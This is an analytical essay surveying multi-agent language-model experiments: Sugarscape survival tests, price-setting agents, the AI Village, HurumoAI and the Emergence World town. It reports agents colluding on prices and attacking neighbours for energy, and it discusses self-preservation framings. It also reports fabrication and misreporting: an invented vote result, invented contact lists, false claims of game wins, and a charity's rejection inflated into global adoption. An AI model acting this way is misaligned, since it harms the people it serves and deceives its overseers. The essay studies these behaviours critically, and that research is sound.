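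1. The agent wrote a message, which went to every agent within five squares.
2. It wrote a summary of its situation, based on its last summary and the messages it had received. This was its only memory.
3. It moved one square or stayed where it was.

The scaffold demanded a message at every step, so the experiment can't show whether the agents would have started talking unasked.

Although the grid was empty, the agents wrote about caves, hills, trees and treasure, and these inventions spread among agents within range of each other. Hashtags spread too. Agent 0 used "#cooperation" in step 1, agent 1 copied it, and agent 8 picked it up after joining them. Agents that had met others often stayed put, while those that hadn't mostly kept walking. Agent 9 doesn't fit this pattern well, because it was near other agents only in the first step but still often stayed put.

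The agents also answered the 93 questions of the Myers–Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 personality types. Nine of the ten agents started with the same type, and after 100 steps the group had five types. This change is smaller than it sounds, because the agents had started near the midpoint on three of the test's four scales, where a few different answers could change an agent's type. Agent 9 had a different type at the start, even though it differed from the others only in its name and coordinates.

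The better evidence comes from varying how far messages could travel, from 0 to 25 squares, with ten runs for each range. At range 0, the scaffold still called the model three times per step, but each agent received only the text "No Messages". These agents rarely stayed in place, their hashtags soon vanished, and they had fewer personality types than agents that could exchange messages. So the number of calls can't explain the greater variety among agents that could exchange messages, though the amount of text might.

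As the message range grew, agents wrote about more topics, but what they wrote on each topic became more alike. At range 25, where a message reaches the whole grid, almost no new hashtags appeared. A limited range seems to let small groups develop their own vocabulary before it reaches the other agents.

### The same agent alone and in company

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, made a closer comparison with a much larger model, Qwen3-122B. Each run had eight copies of the model. Half of them received one private brief about how to divide a budget, and half received another. In one scenario the budget was $10 million for community grants, and in the other it was $5 million for helping a workforce adapt to AI. Three of the conditions show what company does:

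- In company, the agents held 30 rounds of conversations in pairs, within two separate groups.
- Alone, each agent spent 30 rounds reasoning privately about the same brief. The scaffold made the same number of calls as in the social condition, 720 to generate text and 240 to update memories.
- With the brief only, the agents did nothing between the first measurement and the last.

The measurement was a ten-question personality test that had nothing to do with budgets. It gives a score for each of five traits, and an agent's drift is the sum of the absolute changes,

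d = Σ |score after − score before|.

| Average drift | Grants | Workforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Alone for 30 rounds | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| In company for 30 rounds | 1.68 | 1.63 |

The agents that did nothing still drifted because the model answered the test at temperature 0.7, so its answers varied by chance. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the test at temperature 0, this drift disappeared, but the agents that had been with other agents still drifted by more than 1.

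Agents that interacted with others clearly drifted more than agents that did nothing (p = 0.0008 and 0.004). But agents working alone showed about three-quarters of that increase, and the remaining difference could be chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Most of the drift seems to come from running for 30 rounds and accumulating text, although the paper's title attributes it to social interaction. With eight runs with other agents and five alone, the experiment could also have missed a modest social effect.

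The presence of other agents had a more distinctive effect on what the agents wrote about the budget. Agents in the same group came to state their beliefs in similar words, which did not happen among the solitary agents. This is consistent with the shared hashtags on the grid.

This experiment holds the model, the briefs, the memory policy and the number of calls fixed, so it is unusually well controlled. But the agents had an assigned subject and no tools to explore with, and a personality test doesn't measure initiative.

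If an agent's accumulated text causes much of its drift, giving that text to another agent should change the second agent too. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, tried this with fifty agents that had written personas, lasting memories and no goals. The agents could post publicly, send private messages or join group workspaces, and the scaffold woke them when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes without activity. At saved points, the researchers swapped either personas or memories within twenty pairs of agents. Both kinds of swap moved an agent's measured behaviour about 60% of the way towards its partner's, and swapping memories had a slightly larger effect. This makes it more plausible that the island agent that drew figures for a whole day did so because of its notes.

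Alisch and colleagues also ran the same world ten times. In every run, the agents first contacted many others and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Some pairs recurred across runs more often than the agents' general sociability would predict, but only with the main combination of model, personas and platforms. The narrowing to a few partners is therefore better supported than any particular friendship, a difference that a single run could not have shown.

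### Neighbours and cooperation

Neighbours are useful to an agent if they know something it doesn't, but copies of one model often begin with the same ideas. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), groups of sixteen agents, connected in eight network shapes, searched a space for high payoffs. Network shape made a significant difference when the agents were told to randomise their first choices, but not by default. Without that instruction, the copies probably started with similar choices and had little to report to each other.

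The agents in an older experiment had more reason to talk. In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) placed agents in three competitive situations, mostly using a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. They kept the prompts free of suggestions such as "you may cooperate" and giveaway terms such as "price war".

In the first situation, 24 players each picked a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won a dollar. Tied winners each got a dollar, so everybody could win by choosing the same number. The spread of choices shrank as the number of discussion rounds rose from zero to three. Players told to cooperate all chose the same number after one round. The others converged more slowly, so they were not simply following a hidden instruction to cooperate. But the shrinking spread could also have come from copying, since later speakers could read what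 earlier ones had written.

The second situation gives stronger evidence. Two firms repeatedly set prices, each aiming to maximise its own profit. At a price of 6, neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, while 8 was the best price for the two together. Firms that couldn't talk settled at around 7 by round 400. Firms that could talk began making price agreements within 30 rounds and ended up near 8. When Wu and colleagues took the record of a talking pair and cut off communication after round 400, prices settled between 7 and 8. Conversation evidently helped keep prices high, though the firms also learned some restraint from the price history alone.

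The agents chose to collude, which went significantly beyond their instructions. However, they had a profit goal, and the scaffold prompted them to talk every round. They showed initiative in how they pursued that goal rather than in choosing it.

In the third situation, 100 agents had to leave a room with three exits. After 50 rounds, an average of 100.0 agents had escaped when they could talk and 99.8 when they could not, a difference of only one agent in 500 over the five runs. Wu and colleagues write that the results strongly demonstrate a benefit of communication, because only the talking agents all escaped in every run. The gap was larger after 30 rounds, at 92.2 against 88.4, but after 15 rounds more agents had escaped without talking.

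### Removing awareness of the neighbours

*Project Sid* (2024), from the company Altera, removed the agents' knowledge of each other but kept the neighbours. Thirty agents with identical personalities lived in a Minecraft village for 20 minutes, running on GPT-4o, also an older model. Their scaffold had a "social awareness" module that built profiles of what other agents seemed to want. Every five to ten seconds, each agent used this information to write itself a new social goal. GPT-4o later sorted these goals into roles.

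With the module, the agents took on roles such as farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith, and mostly kept them. Their actions matched their roles, with guards crafting fences and farmers gathering seeds. Without the module, roles were more uniform and didn't last. In a separate simulation with 50 agents, removing the social modules made relationships more neutral.

So being near other agents was not enough to produce a division of labour. The scaffold also had to include information in the prompts about what the others were doing. The measure may account for part of this result, because the roles were inferred from social goals, and the ablation removed the information that agents used to write those goals. Action counts for the agents without the module would help settle whether it does.

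The agents chose their own roles, but the goal in their prompt largely determined which roles there were to choose from. All thirty agents had the goal of surviving together and building an efficient village. When Altera changed the goal to creating a martial society, scouts and strategists appeared, and when the goal was an artistic society, there were curators and collectors.

*Project Sid* also tested agents that were too far apart to meet. They collected an average of 17 different items in half an hour. This test can't show how the village agents would behave alone, because the separated agents were instructed to explore and gather items.

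### Energy, sharing and killing

Scarcity could give agents a reason to act even without a goal in the prompt. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested eight models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and reproducing uses 150. An agent gains 50 by stepping on a food source and dies if it runs out of energy. Agents can also give energy to others nearby, or kill them and take theirs.

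In a world with plenty of food and at most 60 agents, the GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. The Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked, while the GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly tried to reproduce. Once they had enough energy, the GPT-4.1-mini agents settled near the food, but the GPT-4o agents kept exploring, so hunger was not necessary for exploration.

In the scarcity test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. The table shows how often agents attacked or shared. It also shows how often they complied with a separate instruction to fetch treasure, by a safe route or through lethal poison.

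| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared | Complied, safe route | Complied, poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
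| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, so each probably comes from six trials, and GPT-4o's 83% would be five attacks. One GPT-4o agent wrote to its neighbour, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." According to the abstract, the strongest models had attack rates of over 80%, but only GPT-4o reached that rate. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are newer, never attacked. All eight models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

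These trials also can't show how much of the killing was due to scarcity. The world with plenty had many more agents and ran for 1,000 steps, and the researchers did not report a matched trial in which the same two agents stood next to each other with food around them. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) has a better design for measuring this. Four agents share a battery for 13 turns, and their starting power is set at one of three levels. At the two higher levels they have enough to survive without drawing on the battery, and at the lowest level all four can survive only if they divide it fairly.

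Another way to vary scarcity is to reduce what agents can earn. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents earn energy by doing jobs and use it when deciding what to do. The researchers halved the number of jobs on offer from 12 to 6 per round. The larger models were then active for fewer rounds on average, but three small models stayed active throughout. Two agents took on more hard jobs than before and handled them better. The researchers tentatively suggest that a short list makes the good jobs easier to find. Halving the number of jobs also shortened the agents' prompts, so the test didn't vary scarcity alone.

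### Refusing to cross the poison

The treasure test put an assigned task in conflict with survival. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied every time when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when they had to cross the poison. With six trials per model in each condition, the drop for any one model is borderline (p ≈ 0.06 by Fisher's exact test). The same drop in all three models is hard to attribute to chance.

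It is less clear that these agents were protecting themselves. According to their prompt, an agent that steps on poison "will die soon", and a dead agent can't collect treasure, so an agent that cared only about the task might also hesitate. Even the models that complied every time got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route, which suggests that they counted as complying if they entered the poison, whether or not they reached the treasure.

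A simple control would replace the poison with a trap that sends the agent back to the start. If agents avoided the trap as much as the poison, they would probably be avoiding failure at the task. If they walked into the trap but not the poison, self-preservation would be a better explanation.

### Whether the wording prompts the behaviour

Masumori and Ikegami gave their agents no survival goal, but the prompt was hardly neutral. Each agent read that it could "attack and kill other agents" to get their energy. At every step, it also read a list of who had attacked it, described its "thoughts and feelings", and filled in a form with optional lines for sharing and attacking. This setup resembles the opening of many stories in which two starving characters have one ration left.

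The researchers tried "attack and eliminate" and plain "attack" in preliminary tests and saw similar behaviour, so the word "kill" probably did not cause it. But all three wordings still give agents the option to attack.

The evidence on reproduction has the same problem. In a world with plenty of food and no sharing or attacking, GPT-4o-mini agents multiplied rapidly, which Masumori and Ikegami take as a sign of "intrinsic reproductive drives". But "reproduce" was one of six moves offered to the agents, and an agent that picked moves at random would also have reproduced when it had the resources to. Masumori and Ikegami compared the agents' movements with a random walk, and their claim about reproduction needs a similar baseline.

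Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the original attacks may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. The attacks could equally have depended on how the text framed the situation, since the energy rules were the same in both versions. The drop is only suggestive, with six trials per version (p ≈ 0.08), and the added sentence did not change how often Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked.

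A list of possible actions can act as a suggestion, even without talk of killing. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a grid world where agents have limited energy and lifespans, the prompt lists only the actions possible at that moment, so taking energy from another agent appears on the list when one is nearby. In one run, an agent was repeatedly taking energy from its neighbour by step 3 and announced that it was "observing results". The neighbour took energy back in self-defence. The first agent then decided to document the mutual theft and went north to look for resources.

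Wording may affect initiative as well as aggression. *OpenLife* (2026) describes six agents on Discord that at first wrote almost entirely in reply to others. The researchers then described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world" and relabelled the roles in their transcripts from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". Spontaneous messages rose steeply, but the researchers made other changes during the run and say they can't isolate the cause.

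A Sugarscape experiment could separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the story by keeping every number the same and changing the words. Energy would become points, death would become leaving the board, and an attack would become a move that takes all of another player's points and removes that player. If GPT-4o attacked as often in this version, the payoffs would explain its behaviour better than the talk of death. A version in which an attack gains nothing would also help, because an agent that still attacked could hardly be doing it to survive.

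## Agents that share a chat room and have their own computers

In the AI Village, agents that run on different models share a group chat, and each has its own computer with internet access. They can do more than agents on a grid, which could do little besides talk, move and compete for food. The British non-profit Sage has run the Village since April 2025. Staff usually set a new goal every one to three weeks, but in some periods they let the agents choose their own goals.

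### How the Village runs

Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes a typical agent loop. Each prompt includes the agent's memory, recent chat messages and the agent's own recent actions. The agent can click on the screen, run commands or post in the chat, and it gets a screenshot after each action. Every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what to remember, then clears the rest of the context. If the memory grows too long, the agent has to condense it. The memory carries over when the goal changes.

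The Village began with four agents that ran for two hours each weekday. It has since grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day, according to *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* by Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project.

A staff member announces each goal in the chat and typically sends one to four more messages during the week. In the first months, viewers could also write in the chat. They helped the agents, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. Binksmith writes that the chat was open to viewers from April to August 2025, but Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Sage closed it partway through a merchandise contest that ended in July. People can still email the agents, which now need approval before they contact strangers.

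### What the agents chose

Sage calls the short breaks between goals "holidays", and since August 2025 it has also given the agents whole weeks to do what they like. The table shows seven free periods, taken from the timeline on Sage's website, AI Digest, and from the site's pages on individual weeks. A Claude model wrote the summaries on these pages, which carry a warning about possible inaccuracies.

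| Start | What staff asked for | What the agents mainly did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Whatever they liked | Wrote a 160-sentence story together, then planned an event for 100 people |
| July 2025 | Whatever they liked | Tried to repair their merchandise stores |
| 13 August 2025 | Whatever they liked, plus ideas for using human helpers | Planned one joint project |
| 25 August 2025 | Whatever they liked | Continued games, searches and bug reports from the week before |
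| October 2025 | Individual goals, preferably not all the same | Worked on mostly separate projects |
| December 2025 | New individual goals, with clearing their inboxes as a side-quest | Wrote letters, cleared inboxes, catalogued supposed bugs and built a dashboard |
| February 2026 | Something new, without sleeping or waiting | Started separate projects, then built a shared history of the Village |

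In the early free periods, the agents mostly kept doing what they had been assigned in the weeks before. At the end of August, right after a week of games, Claude Opus 4 kept playing the number puzzle 2048 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept attempting Sudokus, according to AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started something new, a newsletter with eight articles on AI. The agents that continued their earlier work probably did so because their memories still listed it as unfinished.

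Later messages asked for new activities, and their wording seems to have affected what the agents chose. In October, a staff member suggested that the agents shouldn't all pick the same goal and asked them to avoid documents, spreadsheets and bug reports. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes a wide range of choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made computer-generated art, o3 wrote a program to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, GPT-5 archived AI research papers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to automate a news digest. Claude Opus 4.1 surveyed online learning sites, but by the third day it was writing a document on AI ethics.

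In December, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 chose to clear their inboxes, which the opening message had suggested as a side-quest. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose philosophical correspondence with humans. These choices fit the notebook experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy and GPT-5 gave itself projects. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had spent the October week on art, so the model alone doesn't determine what an agent chooses to do.

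### Whether the choices converged

The agents converged most clearly during the August holiday, after staff asked for ideas for a new tool that would let them request help from humans. AI Digest's *Holiday* lists different first proposals, including a photo scavenger hunt from o3, a time capsule from Claude Opus 4 and a cookbook from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents then agreed on a photo challenge, which grew the next day into the "Global Data Mosaic", a plan to collect photos and environmental readings from volunteers. Kozobarich credits the scavenger hunt to Gemini and writes that the project reached its full size within five minutes, as the agents praised each other's ideas and added time capsules, dashboards and a relay across 24 time zones. In both accounts, the agents combined ideas more than they chose between them. Most of the agents still couldn't type in their own form when the holiday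 ended.

In February 2026, the agents converged on shared projects although nobody had asked them to work together. They began with separate ones, such as a toolkit for park clean-ups and a calendar-file checker. According to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026), several agents then joined an archive of the Village's history, and later an event log started by Claude Opus 4.6, which grew from 55 entries to 487 by the end of the period. The log was easy to join because each agent could research different dates. The opening message may also have nudged the agents towards history, since it announced the retirement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gave details of its 293 days in the Village.

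Much of the output in that period was about the Village itself: the archive, the log, an operations handbook, and 52 essays by Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly about how agents work together. Evidently, a group of agents can take itself as its subject even when it has internet access. A project with an outsider had the same theme. In *A call for experiments in LLM villages*, Carrigan (2026) describes what felt like "a nascent research collaboration" with Claude Opus 4.5, which began with a conversation and led to a joint call for more such experiments.

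When the agents had assigned goals, their work more often involved people outside the group. They raised about $2,000 for charity, sold merchandise and recruited 39 people for an experiment. But some habits appeared with or without an assigned goal. The agents documented supposed bugs in weeks when they could do anything, and also during a debating contest, despite repeated reminders to debate.

Goals can also be partly assigned and partly self-chosen. During the May 2025 holiday, the agents planned an event at which 100 people would celebrate a story. The opening message in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) suggests that a staff member then wrote this up as their official goal. In another week, according to AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!*, the agents elected DeepSeek-V3.2 as the leader who would choose everyone's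 goal.

### A week of games that nobody won

In August 2025, AI Village staff told seven agents to complete as many games as possible in five days, playing for three hours a day. The agents could choose any free game, but none of them won a game, according to the staff account *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*.

| Agent | What it did | How far it got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Minesweeper, and a scoresheet for the contest | Never came close to winning |
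| Grok 4 | Chess against a weak computer player, then Minesweeper | Finished no game |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Mahjong solitaire, a strategy game, Sudoku | Matched no tiles and finished no Sudoku |
| Claude Opus 4 | Minesweeper, 2048, a word game | Three doublings short of finishing 2048; solved one of six word puzzles |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Four other games, then mostly 2048 | Scored slightly more than Opus 4 in 2048 |
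| Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 19 games, then one that advances by waiting | Made some progress in the waiting game |
| o3 | One session of 2048, then a search for a spreadsheet | Found no spreadsheet |

The agents often misread the boards and clicked in the wrong places. Gemini tried so many games mainly because it mistook its own misclicks for faults in the games and declared one after another broken.

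GPT-5 left the contest to keep a spreadsheet of the standings. It spent a day and a half of the five days writing the sheet and trying to share it, but entered little beyond the column headings. Nobody had asked it to keep score, though doing so is natural in a contest with a winner. The task also depended on there being other players to rank.

o3 spent nearly the whole week of the games searching its browser history and online drive for a spreadsheet that probably never existed. In the August holiday, it had made an "environment matrix" listing which browsers worked with the form, and its memory was still full of tasks about this matrix when the games began. It added the new goal without deleting the old tasks. On the first day, staff told it to follow the goal. It played 2048 for one session, announced that it would continue, and went back to searching. Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?*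 describes OpenAI models in general as wandering off to track the scores, which is not what o3 was doing.

The search continued into the free week that followed. When administrators told o3 that the sheet had never existed, it responded by creating a "reconstructed" version for the other agents to fill in from memory. o3's apparent fixation may therefore just be the effect of a few lines in its memory file. Staff could have tested this by deleting those lines and seeing whether o3 started to play, much as Cloos and colleagues deleted beliefs from their island agents' notes.

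Some agents copied each other's choice of game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took up 2048 after Claude Opus 4 did, and Grok briefly tried Minesweeper, which GPT-5 was playing. Sage later repeated the games goal without letting agents share information in the chat. Tekofsky reports that agents then stuck with their first game, and that the agents who had copied others scored more than they would have alone. This is the closest the Village has come to isolating the effect of other agents, but she doesn't give the number of repeats or the scores. Even with the chat, GPT-5 kept to its first game, and Gemini switched constantly without following another agent's example.

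When sixteen agents played again in June 2026, most of them on newer models, they reported many wins. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) credits Claude Opus 4.6 with twelve wins. Many of the games were text adventures or simple terminal games, which suit a language model better than a board shown in a screenshot, so the newer models may account for only part of the improvement.

### What company adds, and what it costs

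Agents divided work best when the pieces were independent. For the event log, agents announced which entry numbers they had taken so others could start from the next free one. Two agents had GitHub accounts whose contributions outsiders couldn't see, and other agents copied their work across. Handing over work was much harder. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two and a half days trying to receive a single file, until Gemini 3 Pro pasted it into the chat in 24 chunks.

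Agents that work together can also end up waiting for each other, or stopping when another agent stops. In the October free week, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini passed personality-test data back and forth for a joint chart, and the next day a staff member reminded everyone to focus on their own goals and stop waiting around. Hindustan Times quotes a message from Gemini to another agent about a document: "I will wait until you take responsibility and fix it." Kozobarich writes that once one agent announced that it was finishing for the day, others did the same.

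Agents could correct each other's errors when one of them checked a record. While the agents were organising their 2025 event, viewers called for a public vote on whether o3 should remain leader. According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, o3 made up a result in its own favour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then counted the votes and found that nine of the 13 were against o3, which gave up the role.

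But the agents also spread errors to one another. For the same event, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents agreed that it existed, and Tekofsky estimates that this wasted more than eight hours of the Village's time. She also reports that Gemini's complaints about broken software led other agents to doubt their own computers. In December, the two Gemini agents compiled an "Atlas of Friction" about such faults. A staff member told them that the cause was nearly always their own wrong input, and Gemini 3 Pro then dropped the project. The two had reinforced each other's mistake, somewhat like two copies of a model in open conversation.

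Records don't always settle a dispute. In a later game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the chat that it was one, then denied saying so. Claude Opus 4.6 presented the timestamped logs. According to Kozobarich, the other agents began to doubt the logs anyway, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

It is unclear whether working in a group makes the agents more effective overall. According to Tekofsky, Sage has had single agents pursue a few of the Village's goals, and they were typically about as effective as the whole group. She doesn't say which goals or how Sage judged success. If the comparison is right, the other agents mostly change what an agent spends its time on, and waiting and shared mistakes roughly cancel the benefits of dividing work.

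### Invented achievements

The agents' own reports of what they did are unreliable. During the games week, Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to have won at mahjong, although it had not matched any tiles. Claude Opus 4 declared victory at Minesweeper after flagging four of ten mines. The machine-written summary in AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025) reports both as wins and names Opus 4.1 as the likely champion. Accounts of the free weeks come from the same kind of summary. They are probably right in broad terms about which projects the agents chose, but their claims of success need separate evidence.

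In a larger case, the Claude agents built an online tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, as part of a goal to reduce global poverty. They emailed charities about it, and only Heifer International answered, with two polite rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that the reply was therefore "social proof". The claim grew over successive emails, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing that Heifer had adopted the tool and Claude Opus 4.1 eventually writing that Heifer was deploying it globally. Opus 4.1 had received one of the rejections itself, and its memory contained both the rejection and the claim of social proof.

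When the agents later promoted a puzzle game, most of them began making false claims after five to ten emails, even though no false claim from another agent had prompted them. Across the two campaigns, the Claude agents attempted about 300 emails in two weeks, most of which contained errors or inventions. These agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful.

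Tekofsky reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so. This rate is a poor measure of how often agents exaggerate, because they made most of their false claims without stating any such intention.

Newer models may correct themselves more often. A later AI Digest entry describes Claude Opus 5 retracting six faulty "disproofs" in August 2026. Retractions show that an agent checks some of its claims, but they don't show how many false claims remain.

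### A joke that used up the credits

In 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up called HurumoAI with AI agents and was its only human. Its product was Sloth Surf, an app that wastes time on the internet for the user. Tangermann's *Company Run Almost Entirely by AI-Generated Employees Descends Into Chaos* retells Ratliff's account, in which the agents made small talk about their weekends and reported on development, user testing and marketing that had never happened.

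In one of these chats, Ratliff joked about holding an offsite, or staff trip. The agents started planning it at once, and the one acting as chief technology officer proposed strategy sessions with ocean views. Ratliff left the chat to do other work, and the agents kept planning until they had used up the $30 of credits he had bought to run them.

Organising a trip that nobody wanted looks like initiative, but the agents may simply have mistaken a joke for an instruction. The more general problem is that nothing ended the exchange. A message in a group chat can act as a continuation trigger for everyone who receives it, and any reply is then a trigger too. Suppose that each message reaches n other agents and that each of them replies with probability p. One message then leads to an average of

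m = n·p

replies. If m is below 1, the exchange ends after an average of 1/(1 − m) messages, counting the first. With five other agents and p = 15%, m is 0.75 and the average is four messages. With p = 25%, m is 1.25, and about 45% of opening messages would start an exchange that never ends by itself, even though each agent ignores three messages out of four.

These numbers are invented, and real agents don't reply independently at a fixed rate, but the calculation shows why a habit that is harmless in a small group can be expensive in a larger one. At p = 15%, raising the number of other agents from five to ten doubles m to 1.5, even though no agent is more likely to reply to a given message. People usually end such conversations because they lose interest or have something else to do, as Ratliff did, but an agent that the scaffold calls only when a message arrives has no other task to turn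 to.

The credit limit eventually stopped the agents, but a company-wide spending limit also stops useful work. A cap on the number of replies one human remark can set off would be more precise, and so would a rule that agents need confirmation before starting a new project. Asking the agents to be brief might lower p, but stopping would still depend on the models.

In the Village, the scaffold calls the agents whether or not anyone writes to them, and they all stop at the end of the working day. But they have no reliable sign that they have finished. During the games week, Grok 4 posted more than 40 messages in under 20 seconds, most of them variations on "Stopping" and "Done". Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, once quit 80 minutes early after a series of technical failures. Sage added an automatic message that tells idle agents to act, and DeepSeek-V3.2 received it six times during the 2026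 games. Like the automatic message on the island, these reminders make the agents' activity harder to interpret.

### Why the Village can't isolate causes

Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site, and Tekofsky calls its events "existence proofs". These events show that something can happen, but not how often or why. With few exceptions, each model has only one agent, with one accumulated memory. If Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps blaming its software, the model may have that tendency, or notes the agent saved after a run of early misclicks may sustain the belief. Running several fresh copies of Gemini with empty memories would help distinguish between these explanations.

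Nearly everything else changes over time too. Sage adds new models, removes some old ones, lengthens the working day and revises the instructions after incidents. It also usually puts the most capable model from each leading developer in one chat room and the rest in another, so any difference between the rooms could come from the models themselves or from the other models they share a room with. A simulated town that gives each model its own world avoids this problem.

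The agents raised about $2,000 in their 2025 charity fundraiser but only $510 in 2026, when they ran on much more capable models. Tekofsky, in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to weaker interest from human viewers, who had been the main donors. By 2026, viewers could no longer write in the chat, and agents had become less of a novelty. Comparing the two totals can't separate these causes, and the drop alone would misleadingly suggest that better models are worse at raising money.

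In an informal test, Sage ran a second Claude Opus 4.5 agent on a different scaffold for four months, and staff noticed no major difference in competence, according to Binksmith. This is mild evidence that the scaffold matters little, but equally competent agents can still choose different activities, and both agents were reading the same chat.

Sage has released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, who could use them to check the accounts of copying and convergence by tracing who first mentioned an idea and who took it up afterwards. But researchers can't tell from the transcripts what the same agents would have done without each other. To test that, Sage could save every agent's memory and computer just before a free week, then run the week several times from that point, with the chat off in half of the runs.

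## Ten agents in a simulated town with 120 tools

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by the company Emergence AI with five copies of a simulated town, each with the same ten characters, rules and tools. In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and in the fifth they ran on a mixture of the four. This design separates the effect of an agent's model from the effect of its companions somewhat better than the AI Village can. The towns were meant to run for fifteen days, and their logs date from March and April 2026.

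### Places, energy and votes

The town has more than 40 locations, and its clock and weather follow New York's. Agents can read the news and search the web. They can act only through tools, and even speaking is a tool call. Each agent's memory consists of an automatic record of events, a diary, and notes on its relationships with the others.

There are more than 120 tools, but the scaffold doesn't offer them all at once. About 30 are always available, including walking somewhere, sending a message and writing in the diary. Another 40 or so appear when the agent's recent reasoning suggests that they are relevant. The rest, up to 50, depend on the situation:

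- Some work only in one place. An agent has to be at the town hall to vote, at the library to do research, and at the police station to file a complaint.
- Some depend on an event. An agent can accept an invitation only if it has one.
- Some need consent. Tools for working together become available once the other agent has agreed.

The software enforces these conditions, so an agent can't get past them by arguing. The agent also can't list all its options at the start, and has to find many of them by going to places and trying things.

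Agents lose energy constantly, and an agent dies if its energy reaches zero. To recharge, it has to go home and spend compute credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting an achievement at Victory Arch, where the agents vote on who deserves a grant. It can also receive credits as a gift or steal them. An agent that doesn't steal therefore depends on the others' votes and gifts to stay alive.

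Any agent at the town hall can propose a change. A proposal passes when 70% of the agents support it, counting the proposer, so in a full town the proposer needs six more votes. An administrator program, separate from the ten agents, then carries out the decision. It can amend the constitution, register a new tool, or create or delete an agent. Deaths make proposals harder to pass, because when only three agents survive, all three must agree to reach 70%.

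### Instructions that conflict

The agents had no shared task, but each character had a role with a long-term aim, such as mapping the town or redesigning its economy. The prompt also includes a list of civic duties, a section headed "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", and an "ultimate goal" that includes living, exploring and thriving, so an agent that toured the town was following the prompt.

The agents' instructions about crime conflict. The prompt and the tool descriptions state that punching, stealing and arson are illegal, but the prompt also lists punching and intimidation among the ways to raise the "influence" score that each agent has to keep up. The description of the arson tool reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads more like guidance for playing a character than a prohibition. Some roles also encourage such acts. The "conflict mediator" is supposed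 to create conflict, with physical confrontations as one of its methods, and the intelligence specialist's role includes the words "Take what you can".

Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create genuine moral dilemmas. The towns are therefore a reasonable test of how a model handles mixed instructions, but a poor test of whether it would turn to crime if nothing in the prompt made crime useful. The Sugarscape study has the same limit.

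The way the scaffold offers tools may also amplify small differences. It offers some tools, including punching and intimidation, when they fit the agent's recent reasoning. An agent that has been reasoning about a quarrel is presumably more likely to be offered the punching tool than one that has been reasoning about the library. Agents would therefore have seen different lists of tools, even though all five towns had the same rules for offering them.

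### Five towns with the same rules

A crime here means a successful punch, theft or arson. The crime totals for the four single-model towns come from Emergence AI's blog post *EMERGENCE WORLD*. For the mixed town, the post gives 352 crimes and the paper 237, and neither explains the difference.

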